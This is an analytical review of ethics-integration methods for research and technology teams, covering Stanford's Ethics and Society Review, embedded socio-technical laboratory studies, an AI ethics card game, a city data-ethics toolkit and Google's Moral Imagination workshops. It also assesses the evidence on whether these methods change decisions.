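By November 2024, when its organisers described it in a letter to the National Science Foundation, the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million (Stanford HAI, 2024). The organisers classify the risks in every proposal and the measures against them. Bias came up in 80% of projects from HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%.

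The letter includes one case with a visible result. Researchers developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised from an example in the template that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool. The panel wanted more, so the researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. Two scientists published an article on the problem in 2022, and the review's organisers developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Other projects can use this work, although Stanford HAI does not mention a change to the algorithm itself.

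### Questions in the laboratory

In socio-technical integration research, a social scientist or humanities scholar spends months in a laboratory and regularly discusses the researchers' decisions with them. Erik Fisher developed the approach during a 33-month study, according to a report by the STIR project. The scholar aims to influence research in the "midstream", which Flipse et al. define as the stage between the decision to fund research and the use of its results. The scholar helps steer the work in small ways rather than trying to change it radically.

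Fisher (2008), in *Laboratory Engagements*, describes a four-part protocol. The researcher and the visitor identify an opportunity, meaning a problem or decision that has come up. They go through the considerations that limit or favour a certain choice, then the alternatives that seem to be available. Finally, they record the outcome. Over time, this gives them a history of how the work developed and where it could have gone differently.

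Fisher's best-documented case comes from an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. A researcher there wanted to grow carbon nanotubes, extremely thin cylinders of carbon, inside a fibre. Starting the growth requires a catalyst, and the usual choice was ferrocene, an iron compound.

| Part of the protocol | The nanotube experiment |
| --- | --- |
| Opportunity | Could the laboratory grow nanotubes in a fibre? |
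| Considerations | Nobody knew of an application, but it seemed worth trying. The fibre's size and properties made the procedure difficult. |
| Alternatives | At first, ferrocene was the only catalyst that came to mind. Then ferrofluid, a liquid containing magnetic particles, came up as a possibility. |
| Outcome | The experiment with ferrocene failed, and the one with ferrofluid worked. |

Ferrocene was also messy, so the alternative had health and safety advantages. The same researcher later changed how the laboratory disposed of materials, modified the experimental set-up and wrote safety rules. A doctoral dissertation from August 2007 provides evidence of the main change that does not depend on an interview, which is unusual in this field. It records the growth of nanotubes on quartz with ferrofluid as the catalyst, including inside tubes and fibres as small as 50 micrometres.

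The dissertation proves that the choice changed, but not that the questions caused the change. Once ferrocene had failed, the researcher would have needed another catalyst anyway. Fisher believes that the discussions rescued the project, which is plausible because someone who can think of only one option may give up when it fails. The claim would be more convincing if a colleague with a similar problem but no visitor had stuck with ferrocene or abandoned the experiment.

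The decisive question was about alternatives and didn't mention ethics. *Nanotechnology and society*, a summary of the same study, states that no one tried to change the researchers' decisions, only to make the researchers aware that they could change them. The question related to a technical problem that the researcher already wanted to solve, much as the ordinary work of the Los Angeles laboratory gave Shilton's developers reasons to discuss privacy.

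Only one of the three people in Fisher's study changed their practices in this way. Two at first resisted the discussions but later supported them, and all three became more aware of the choices in their work. Fisher found no evidence that, before he arrived, the laboratory had discussed wider social questions when it set priorities, designed experiments or wrote papers. Some early responses were versions of "it's not our job".

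Other scholars have since used the protocol in many laboratories, and the STIR project reports that certain changes in how researchers think and act have become fairly typical of these studies. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* describes a recent example with five early-career researchers, who each completed 12 weekly exercises with the protocol and gave interviews before and after. The exercises are enough to show how a person's answers develop, but the interviews cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of three months of ordinary experience.

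### Repetition, authority and records

| Procedure | When people answered | Who could insist | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RESOLVEDD | During one course project | The teachers | Written reasons for decisions |
| ECCOLA | In every development cycle, by design | Usually only the team itself | Notes on cards, user stories |
| Ethics and Society Review | Before the grant, with further rounds for some | The panel and the funder | Statements, comments and replies |
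| Socio-technical integration research | Regularly, over weeks or months | Nobody | Notes on each decision |

Requiring people to answer the questions affects whether they do. Students who disliked RESOLVEDD completed it anyway, and every Stanford researcher who wanted the funding wrote a statement. Without a requirement, the only participants may be people who already care. But a requirement does not guarantee much beyond the answers. The students stopped using the tool when the course no longer required it, and the stress researchers satisfied the panel with a promise about their papers.

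Fisher had no authority, but he could return when the researcher had a new decision to make, which is probably why repetition matters. A question about catalysts is useful in the week when someone is choosing one, and a questionnaire before the grant would have come too early. The Stanford review takes place before the work begins, so it is better suited to large decisions that are hard to change later, such as what a project is for. A university could use both, though a scholar who spends months in one laboratory costs far more than a panel that reads a few pages about each project.

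The evidence for changed decisions also varies in quality. Stanford's figure of 58% and the four concrete changes come entirely from researchers' accounts of their own projects. The increase in responsibility among the RESOLVEDD students is the investigators' interpretation of what the teams said and wrote. For ECCOLA, the changed ideas appear in the students' own notes. In Fisher's case, the dissertation is independent evidence of the new catalyst, but his account of why it changed comes from conversations he took part in.

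Bernstein and colleagues planned to check each project's commitments once a year, along with its grant report, but neither they nor Stanford HAI has published how many researchers kept their promises. Studies of ethics review at conferences have had a similar gap. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) points out that earlier work looked at single rounds of review and did not consider whether the reviews shaped the research. It follows papers with ethics flags through later submissions, so it can compare versions. Stanford's panel could do much the same for the stress project with little effort, by reading its papers and checking whether each one explains the privacy features.

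## Observation of teams inside companies and a city government

Written records can show that a team dropped a promise, but they seldom show why. Someone has to ask the people involved or spend time with them to find out, and companies dislike letting outsiders hear about the harm their products might do. One group of researchers worked around this reluctance by having teams play a card game and then interviewing the players. Another group placed a researcher in a city government for five weeks. The people who ran Google's ethics workshops have described what happened in them.

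### What Could Go Wrong?

What Could Go Wrong? is a game by Nikolas Martelaro and Wendy Ju, modelled on party games such as Apples to Apples. Each round starts with a random prompt card that names an automated technology, such as "autonomous food delivery". Every player except the Card Czar then chooses a response card, which names a user ("blind user"), an event ("random crashes") or an unlikely circumstance ("locusts"). The Card Czar leads a discussion of what could go wrong in one or all of these combinations, and picks the winning card when the group is ready to move on. With food delivery and "blind user", the players might ask how a blind customer would find a robot waiting silently at the kerb.

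In *Power and Play*, David Gray Widder, Martelaro and two colleagues used the game to study people's licence to critique, the feeling that they may raise a concern. They drew on James Scott's argument that people with little power speak differently when the powerful are listening, and often hide their dissent in jokes and stories. A game might also let people express dissent indirectly.

Many of the teams they approached were reluctant to give them access because the teams' work was sensitive. Four groups, 16 people in all, agreed:

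- five people who develop AI-equipped hardware to observe and help factory workers
- three people at the same American multinational who give ethical guidance on its products
- four people at a European streaming company who build algorithmic features and check them for ethical problems
- four activists who raise awareness of policing and prison technology in their city

Each group played for 90 minutes and completed three to eight rounds. All but one of the players then gave an individual interview, in which they compared the game with their usual discussions of AI ethics. The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average.

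The researchers therefore heard the game themselves but know about ordinary meetings only from what people told them. One advantage of these accounts is that an employee can describe deciding to keep quiet in a meeting, which an observer would probably miss.

### How a concern falls out of scope

Colleagues can set a concern aside without calling it wrong by treating it as out of scope, meaning outside what the team believes it can or will act on. At the streaming company, someone raised the climate impact of large language models in a large meeting. One participant recalled that people were unwilling to listen because the company had told them to use the models. A member of the ethics team enjoyed dystopian science fiction but wouldn't bring such ideas to a formal impact assessment because they wouldn't seem applicable there.

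The invented team with the software for ranking job applicants could easily set aside the designer's point about over-reliance in this way. Someone could say that customers' habits are a matter for the sales department, without having to argue that recruiters do read past the top ten. The designer would then have nothing to argue against, even though her point was unanswered.

Time pressure narrowed the scope further, as people expected colleagues to see a long discussion as a poor use of their time. Some engineers dismissed possible harms as edge cases that would never happen. Discussions also tended to jump to technical solutions, so harms that are hard to measure received less attention. One participant at the streaming company found that its internal ethics questions had the same effect, because they covered details of a model and not its influence on society. Someone on the ethics team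 at the other company similarly found the game more creative than a formal impact assessment. These comments are some evidence that question lists can cause discursive closure, but they are only two people's impressions.

One man on the factory team said ethics wasn't his job, because a specialist committee and a member of his team dealt with it. Other people considered this division of labour a serious problem. Appointing an ethics specialist may therefore lead everyone else in a company to stop thinking about ethics.

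These limits don't apply to every concern. If a problem is big enough to threaten a product's success, people start to call it a product question and take it seriously. This helps people outside the company only when their interests coincide with the company's.

### Who is in the room

Several players spoke more freely in the game because no manager was there. One talked about worker exploitation and the monitoring software on company laptops, and said she would not have done so in front of managers. Random turn-taking in the Responsible and Inclusive Cards gives interns a chance to speak, but their bosses still hear what they say.

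The ethics team did play with its manager, and its members said they felt free to say what they thought. They regarded one another as peers, and criticising products was their job. A manager's presence probably matters less in a team like this than in one that has to ship the product.

Colleagues, as well as managers, can inhibit criticism. At the streaming company's large meetings, enthusiastic emojis and chat messages made it hard to object to a new technology. A participant without an engineering background doubted her own judgment when she disagreed with an engineer who had been there for 20 years. She had also heard that she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreements for the subjects she cared about most.

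The activists had their own norms. One said she might have fooled around more during the game if the other players hadn't been such critical people.

### What the game changed

Players thought the random combinations took them beyond their usual topics. They also interpreted the same card in different ways, which led to more ideas. Since the products on the cards weren't theirs, nobody had to defend a project.

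The clearest example came from the factory team, where the card "Random Crashes" prompted one member to say that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told his teammates, although they worked on physical systems and often had safety discussions in which the information would have been useful.

Even so, Widder and colleagues think such games are unlikely to change products directly. People felt free in the game because nothing depended on it. A member of the ethics team had likewise seen people in training sessions discuss hypothetical cases openly, then become defensive when the conversation turned to their own projects. Someone on the factory team said the team had persistently struggled to turn a good conversation into something it could act on.

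This conclusion is plausible, but the game had little chance to change anything in this study. The prompts weren't about the teams' products, the rules don't require anyone to write down a task, and the researchers didn't check later what the teams had done. The researchers based their prediction on what people told them about their workplaces. But Martelaro helped invent the game, so they had no obvious reason to play down its effects.

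They see more promise in the alliances that players may form. A participant at the streaming company said the session helped her see "who my allies are in this fight". A member of the factory team had discussed job losses from AI with only some of her colleagues because she assumed the others weren't interested. During the game, she heard those others talk about broader subjects for the first time.

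Allies could help in practice, because a manager can easily ignore one person who objects to a feature but may have to hold a meeting if four people object. Colleagues who know each other's views can also support one another on any subject, while a fairness checklist protects someone only when she raises a concern it lists. But nobody has checked whether the players used these alliances. Finding allies this way is also risky, because a player who reveals her views to sympathetic colleagues reveals them to everyone else at the table.

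### A city government's question workshop

For *Why do we do this?*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025) watched a team work on its own projects in an unnamed large European city. Ville Vakkuri had earlier helped design ECCOLA. The city had written a manifesto on the responsible use of data with residents, businesses and public bodies, and had spent five years trying to put it into practice. Its ethics experts and designers had made a workshop toolkit, which teams had been using for about a year when the researchers arrived in autumn 2023.

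Sonja Rattay spent five weeks on site with two technical teams and joined their meetings online for a total of three months before and after the visit. She worked as a designer on one of their projects, a route planner for people with impaired mobility. The researchers conducted 13 formal interviews and attended 30 team meetings and 15 other meetings. They focus on the team that kept using the toolkit. This team had five core members, and the researchers give its members invented names.

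The workshop takes place around a poster as big as a tablecloth and has four steps:

1. The team states what the project is about and who it is for. According to one of the city's ethics experts, this often produces surprises even in teams that have worked together for a long time.
2. The team answers questions that connect the manifesto's values to the project.
3. The team rates itself on each value and lists the risks that go with the low scores.
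4. The team thinks of ways to reduce those risks and decides which matter most. It writes them up as a short brief, which it can cut off the poster and hang by the desks.

An expert leads a team's first workshop, and the city then expects the team to run a smaller version for each new project. One member, the "ethics owner", makes sure this happens. On this team, the ethics owner was Nadine, a data scientist.

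### From the poster to the backlog

Nadine's most important task was to move ideas from the workshop's sticky notes to the team's backlog. The team planned its work in three-week sprints and chose its tasks from the backlog, so any sizeable idea missing from it had no chance of being worked on.

Nadine added to the workshop ideas when she wrote them up as tasks. One idea was to describe a second imagined user of the route planner, with more complicated accessibility needs than the first. She added that someone should do this with a designer. Nobody had asked for that, but she thought the choice of user would shape the project and worried that people would forget to involve the right colleagues. She was also inclined to include research into the user's needs in the same task, because a separate task would slow things down.

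Her teammates appreciated her work. They reviewed one another's tasks, including those from the workshops, and pointed out any that weren't finished. Rattay and colleagues report that the team also used the toolkit to push for changes to its projects.

The researchers set out to study how people felt about the process, not what it produced. They do not report how many tasks from the workshops the team completed, or whether the second user changed the route planner. They could have checked the backlog, since three months contain about four sprints. The study is good evidence that a concern raised in conversation can enter a team's ordinary plans, but weak evidence about whether those plans then change the product.

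Two projects give some idea of what the team could and couldn't change. In one, it had developed a computer vision model to measure how much of each pavement was free of obstacles, so that wheelchair users would know where they could pass. The team then realised that the city could use the same model to fine people for badly parked bicycles or misplaced flowerpots, without making the streets any easier for wheelchair users. It put extra effort into making others aware of this danger. By then the model existed, and one member wondered whether the team should have been doing the project at all.

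The other project was the route planner. Nadine worried that the app might take pressure off the departments responsible for the streets and so help preserve the obstacles it was meant to avoid. During a workshop, the team decided to share its data on obstacles with officials and argue for better streets. It also wanted to tell the public plainly that the first version would not work for everyone. The team could take these sensible steps itself, but it had no authority to make physical changes such as widening pavements.

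### Moral stress

The toolkit's designers hoped people would enjoy the workshops and feel that their work had improved. The team valued the workshops but also became more anxious. Rattay and colleagues describe this worry about meeting one's moral obligations as moral stress, a term from management research. Nursing researchers, who call it moral distress, link it to heavy workloads, time pressure and unclear roles. Nurses with moral distress may avoid morally difficult situations or leave their jobs.

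Within the team, the stress fell mainly on Nadine. She disliked the title of ethics owner because she took responsibility seriously and found it "too much on my shoulder". By turning vague ideas into tasks, she spared her colleagues some difficult decisions but had to make them herself. It helped that the team was kind and used to discussing its work openly.

The stress was harder to relieve in the team's dealings with the rest of the organisation. After the release of ChatGPT, other departments were eager to use AI, and senior managers wanted a version of ChatGPT for the city's staff. In several meetings, team members asked who the project was for and why they were building it. The workshops had taught them to notice problems that a legal department might miss, since a project can comply with every regulation and still seem wrong. The team felt responsible for raising these problems, but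 managers had to approve decisions about them, and some decisions belonged to elected politicians.

The team also worried about residents outside the organisation. The manifesto promised that the use of data would benefit everybody, a standard that no small pilot project could meet. The project did change one junior analyst's behaviour, though the change would not be visible in the software. She began to notice bicycles blocking the pavement and moved them when she could.

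Rattay and colleagues argue that this discomfort is a sign of commitment rather than failure. They recommend debriefing sessions where people can admit to feeling inadequate, and want managers to recognise the emotional cost of the work. Otherwise, people may protect themselves by narrowing what they feel responsible for, which would defeat the toolkit's purpose. The same self-protection may partly explain the appeal of "out of scope" at the companies in *Power and Play*, since the phrase lets the person who uses it stop worrying as well as saving the team time.

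The evidence that the toolkit caused the stress is suggestive at best. The researchers adopted the concept while analysing their notes and did not measure anyone's stress before and after the workshops. Some of the signs are ambiguous, such as team members asking the visitors what they were doing wrong, which could have been anxiety or politeness. A team with so many people interested in its AI work would probably have felt some pressure without the toolkit. The evidence is strongest for Nadine, because the toolkit created the role she found so burdensome.

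The team was also unusually committed. A less interested team might feel less stress because it stopped using the toolkit after the first workshop.

### Google's Moral Imagination workshops

Google's Moral Imagination programme takes its name from the work of the business ethicist Patricia Werhane. Moral imagination is the ability to recognise that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other perspectives that reveal new options or considerations. In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) reported that Google had held more than 50 workshops over two years. They wanted engineers to treat ethics as part of their job and to consider it early in a project, when plans are still easy to change.

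Google already had review boards, but these usually examined projects late. Zevenbergen (2025), one of the programme's ethicists, said in the talk *From Lab to Lifeworld* that rejecting a project after a team has worked on it for two years upsets everyone on the team, which is a poor basis for working together again.

The 2023 version of the workshop had four stages:

1. *Reflection.* The team makes explicit the values that already guide its work.
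2. *Expansion.* Participants act out a story about their technology five or ten years from now and look for people and harms they have overlooked.
3. *Evaluation.* They reason through conflicts between values, using moral theories as tools.
4. *Action.* They write "responsibility objectives" for the project.

According to Zevenbergen, the facilitators approached the first stage indirectly, by asking people why they had joined this team and not another and writing down the answers. The participants then searched these answers for ethical values and typically found between 40 and 60. After a long discussion, they chose the four or five that should matter most. By the end of the role-play, they had usually identified about 20 tensions between these values. Five values form only ten pairs, so the same two values must sometimes conflict in more than one way.

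The facilitators also drew simple graphs, such as one with user well-being on one axis and reduced delay on the other. Participants could point to a place on the graph and discuss what the product would have to do to get there. Zevenbergen found this more productive than having people defend their opinions of a word like "privacy", which some understood as control over information and others as being left alone.

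*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete role-play story called "Intentional Rain". In the story, set in 2034, a Dublin company learns to steer rain clouds towards a region suffering from drought. Six weeks later, the rain has washed away topsoil, a nearby area has become drier, and a neighbouring country is losing its honeybees. Participants play farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers or a spokesperson for the United Nations, and argue at a mock public hearing. The facilitator then asks what mattered most to each group and what each should do next.

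For the workshops at Google, the facilitators wrote stories about the team's own technology with help from science fiction writers who worked at the company. The exercise is similar to Judgment Call, but the workshop participants have more time and an expert to guide them.

A responsibility objective is a commitment to investigate, change or review something. The team can add it to its goals or to the product's requirements document. The hypothetical team building the applicant-ranking software might commit to measuring how often recruiters look beyond the first ten names. If the whiteboard note about over-reliance had been written as an objective like this, it might not have been lost, because someone would have had to report a figure.

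*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with three phases, usually over one or two days. By 2025, the programme had held more than 70 workshops with about 1,000 participants, or roughly 14 people per workshop. Zevenbergen puts the contact time at 8 to 12 hours, which is far longer than a 45-minute Consequence Scanning session. A typical workshop therefore took between 110 and 170 hours of a team's combined working time.

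### What the facilitators report

In 2023, Lange and colleagues said they were making a conceptual case for the method, not testing whether it worked. They found the early results encouraging and announced research to measure the effects. Their 2026 paper describes 24 types of workshop failure, drawn from facilitators' notes, interviews and Benjamin Lange's observation of ten workshops. It still contains no formal evaluation of outcomes.

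Many of the failures involved credibility. In one workshop, a facilitator made a mistake about the design of the team's system, and several participants withdrew from the discussion. They returned only after a more technical colleague admitted the error and showed that the ethical point still applied. Philosophical jargon also put people off. Commitments tended to be more superficial in groups of more than 20, and the facilitators recommend groups of 8 to 16.

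Other failures involved the same obstacles that Widder and colleagues found. Some participants passed responsibility to lawyers or policymakers. Teams under launch pressure often postponed the workshop when they needed it most. In one session, a senior manager presented ethical considerations as justifications for decisions he had already made. He also posted his views in the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be thinking alone.

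The facilitators responded by having people write before they spoke and by inviting junior members by name to contribute. By the afternoon, junior engineers were challenging the manager's earlier points. This suggests that a skilled facilitator can weaken a hierarchy for a day, although calling on quiet people backfired in some other workshops. The result would be stronger if the engineers had still been challenging him a week later.

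The most useful finding for other companies is that facilitators saw signs of continued discussion when teams made responsibility objectives part of their goals or product requirements. Workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect. However, the facilitators did not follow up systematically, and teams that wrote objectives into their plans may already have been more ready to act. Continued discussion also does not show that the products changed.

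Even a written objective can fail for reasons unrelated to ethics. Shortly after one workshop, a corporate restructuring changed the project, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. A presentation and an internal website from the workshop lasted longer and interested neighbouring teams, which Lange and colleagues count as a sign of resilience. These materials were probably good for the company's culture, but they did not preserve the team's commitments about the product.

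Zevenbergen's favourite cases were teams that asked for "ammunition to say no". A vice president might tell a team to explore an idea it considered unethical, and the facilitators would spend a week helping the team prepare a justified refusal. This is the most direct attempt in any of these studies to influence a team's superiors. But Zevenbergen doesn't say what the ideas were or whether the vice presidents accepted the refusals. These teams had also noticed the problem before the workshop began.

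Zevenbergen also describes a workshop about a mistake that Google had already made. When users asked the company's image generator for the founding fathers of the United States, it produced people of different skin colours. He says someone had turned up a setting for diversity after the ethics reviews but before the launch. The group drew a graph with diversity on one axis and historical accuracy on the other, and looked for a position that gave accuracy more weight in historical pictures. This discussion might have been useful before the launch, but it would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, because a review or workshop can only consider the product as it is at the time.

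### Evidence from the people who ran the programme

Everyone who wrote the 2026 paper had worked or done research at Google, and three who still worked there owned shares in its parent company. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out self-serving bias in their judgments. They also disguised the teams to protect confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check the paper's account with the participants.

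Their accounts of failure are more convincing than their accounts of success, because someone promoting the workshops has little reason to invent problems such as a facilitator misunderstanding the technology. But nearly every failure leads to one of the nine design principles they recommend, and they have not tested whether these principles help.

Participation was voluntary as well. The facilitators have no data on teams that declined, which probably included those least interested in ethics.

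The company could have learned more at little extra cost by using a waiting list. Suppose it had randomly assigned half of 70 interested teams to an immediate workshop and the rest to one six months later. Just before the second group's workshops, someone who didn't know which teams had gone first could have compared the two groups' product requirements. If 20% of the waiting teams and 50% of the teams that had already attended had added a new safeguard, the comparison would have had about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. It would have missed most smaller effects.

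### Does management support make the difference?

| | *Power and Play* | Rattay and colleagues | Lange and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 16, in four groups | Mainly one team of five | About 1,000, in more than 70 workshops |
| What the researchers saw | One game per group, then interviews | Daily work for five weeks, and meetings over a longer period | Their own workshops, with some follow-up |
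| Route from talk to product | None | The team's backlog | Goals and product requirements |
| Reported results | Possible alliances | Tasks, a push for project changes, moral stress | Continued discussion of some objectives |

Widder and colleagues were sceptical of corporate ethics tools, while Lange and colleagues were describing a programme they had built. Yet both found that deadlines and senior people limit criticism, and that employees pass ethical questions to someone else. Rattay and colleagues found similar limits in a public body with no product to sell. These findings do not depend on one employer or one type of tool.

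Google's programme weakens part of the sceptical case. The game in *Power and Play* had no connection to anyone's product, but both Google and the city showed that an organisation can make that connection. Doing so takes a person like Nadine or a trained facilitator, and a place in the plans where the team will see the task again.

Managers who support a workshop by giving a team a day or two for it, as Google's evidently did, may still reject a conclusion they dislike, such as a call to cancel a feature or delay a launch. The city's managers had supported the manifesto for years, but the technical team still had no say over some of the decisions that troubled it most. Lange and colleagues concede that team workshops cannot resolve conflicts between commercial pressure and social values. They also warn that teams may reduce their ethical commitments to whatever fits the existing plan.

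The teams that wanted arguments for saying no would be the best place to look for the second kind of support. In each case, executives made a request and the team refused with reasons, so a company could count how often the executives changed their minds. If they usually did, that would seriously challenge the sceptics' view.

Support of the first kind can also end, as it did for Microsoft's Ethics & Society group. Google Research's staff page *Amanda McCroskery* describes a draft of the 2026 paper as a guide for practitioners at other companies and reports 70 workshops over four years. Zevenbergen said in a September 2025 talk that it was time to leave Google. Berkeley Lab's notice of the talk, *From Lab to Lifeworld* (2025), says he was launching his own venture. Three of the seven people who wrote the 2026 paper still worked for Google or Google DeepMind when it came out, but its data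 end in 2025, and it is unclear whether the company still holds the workshops.
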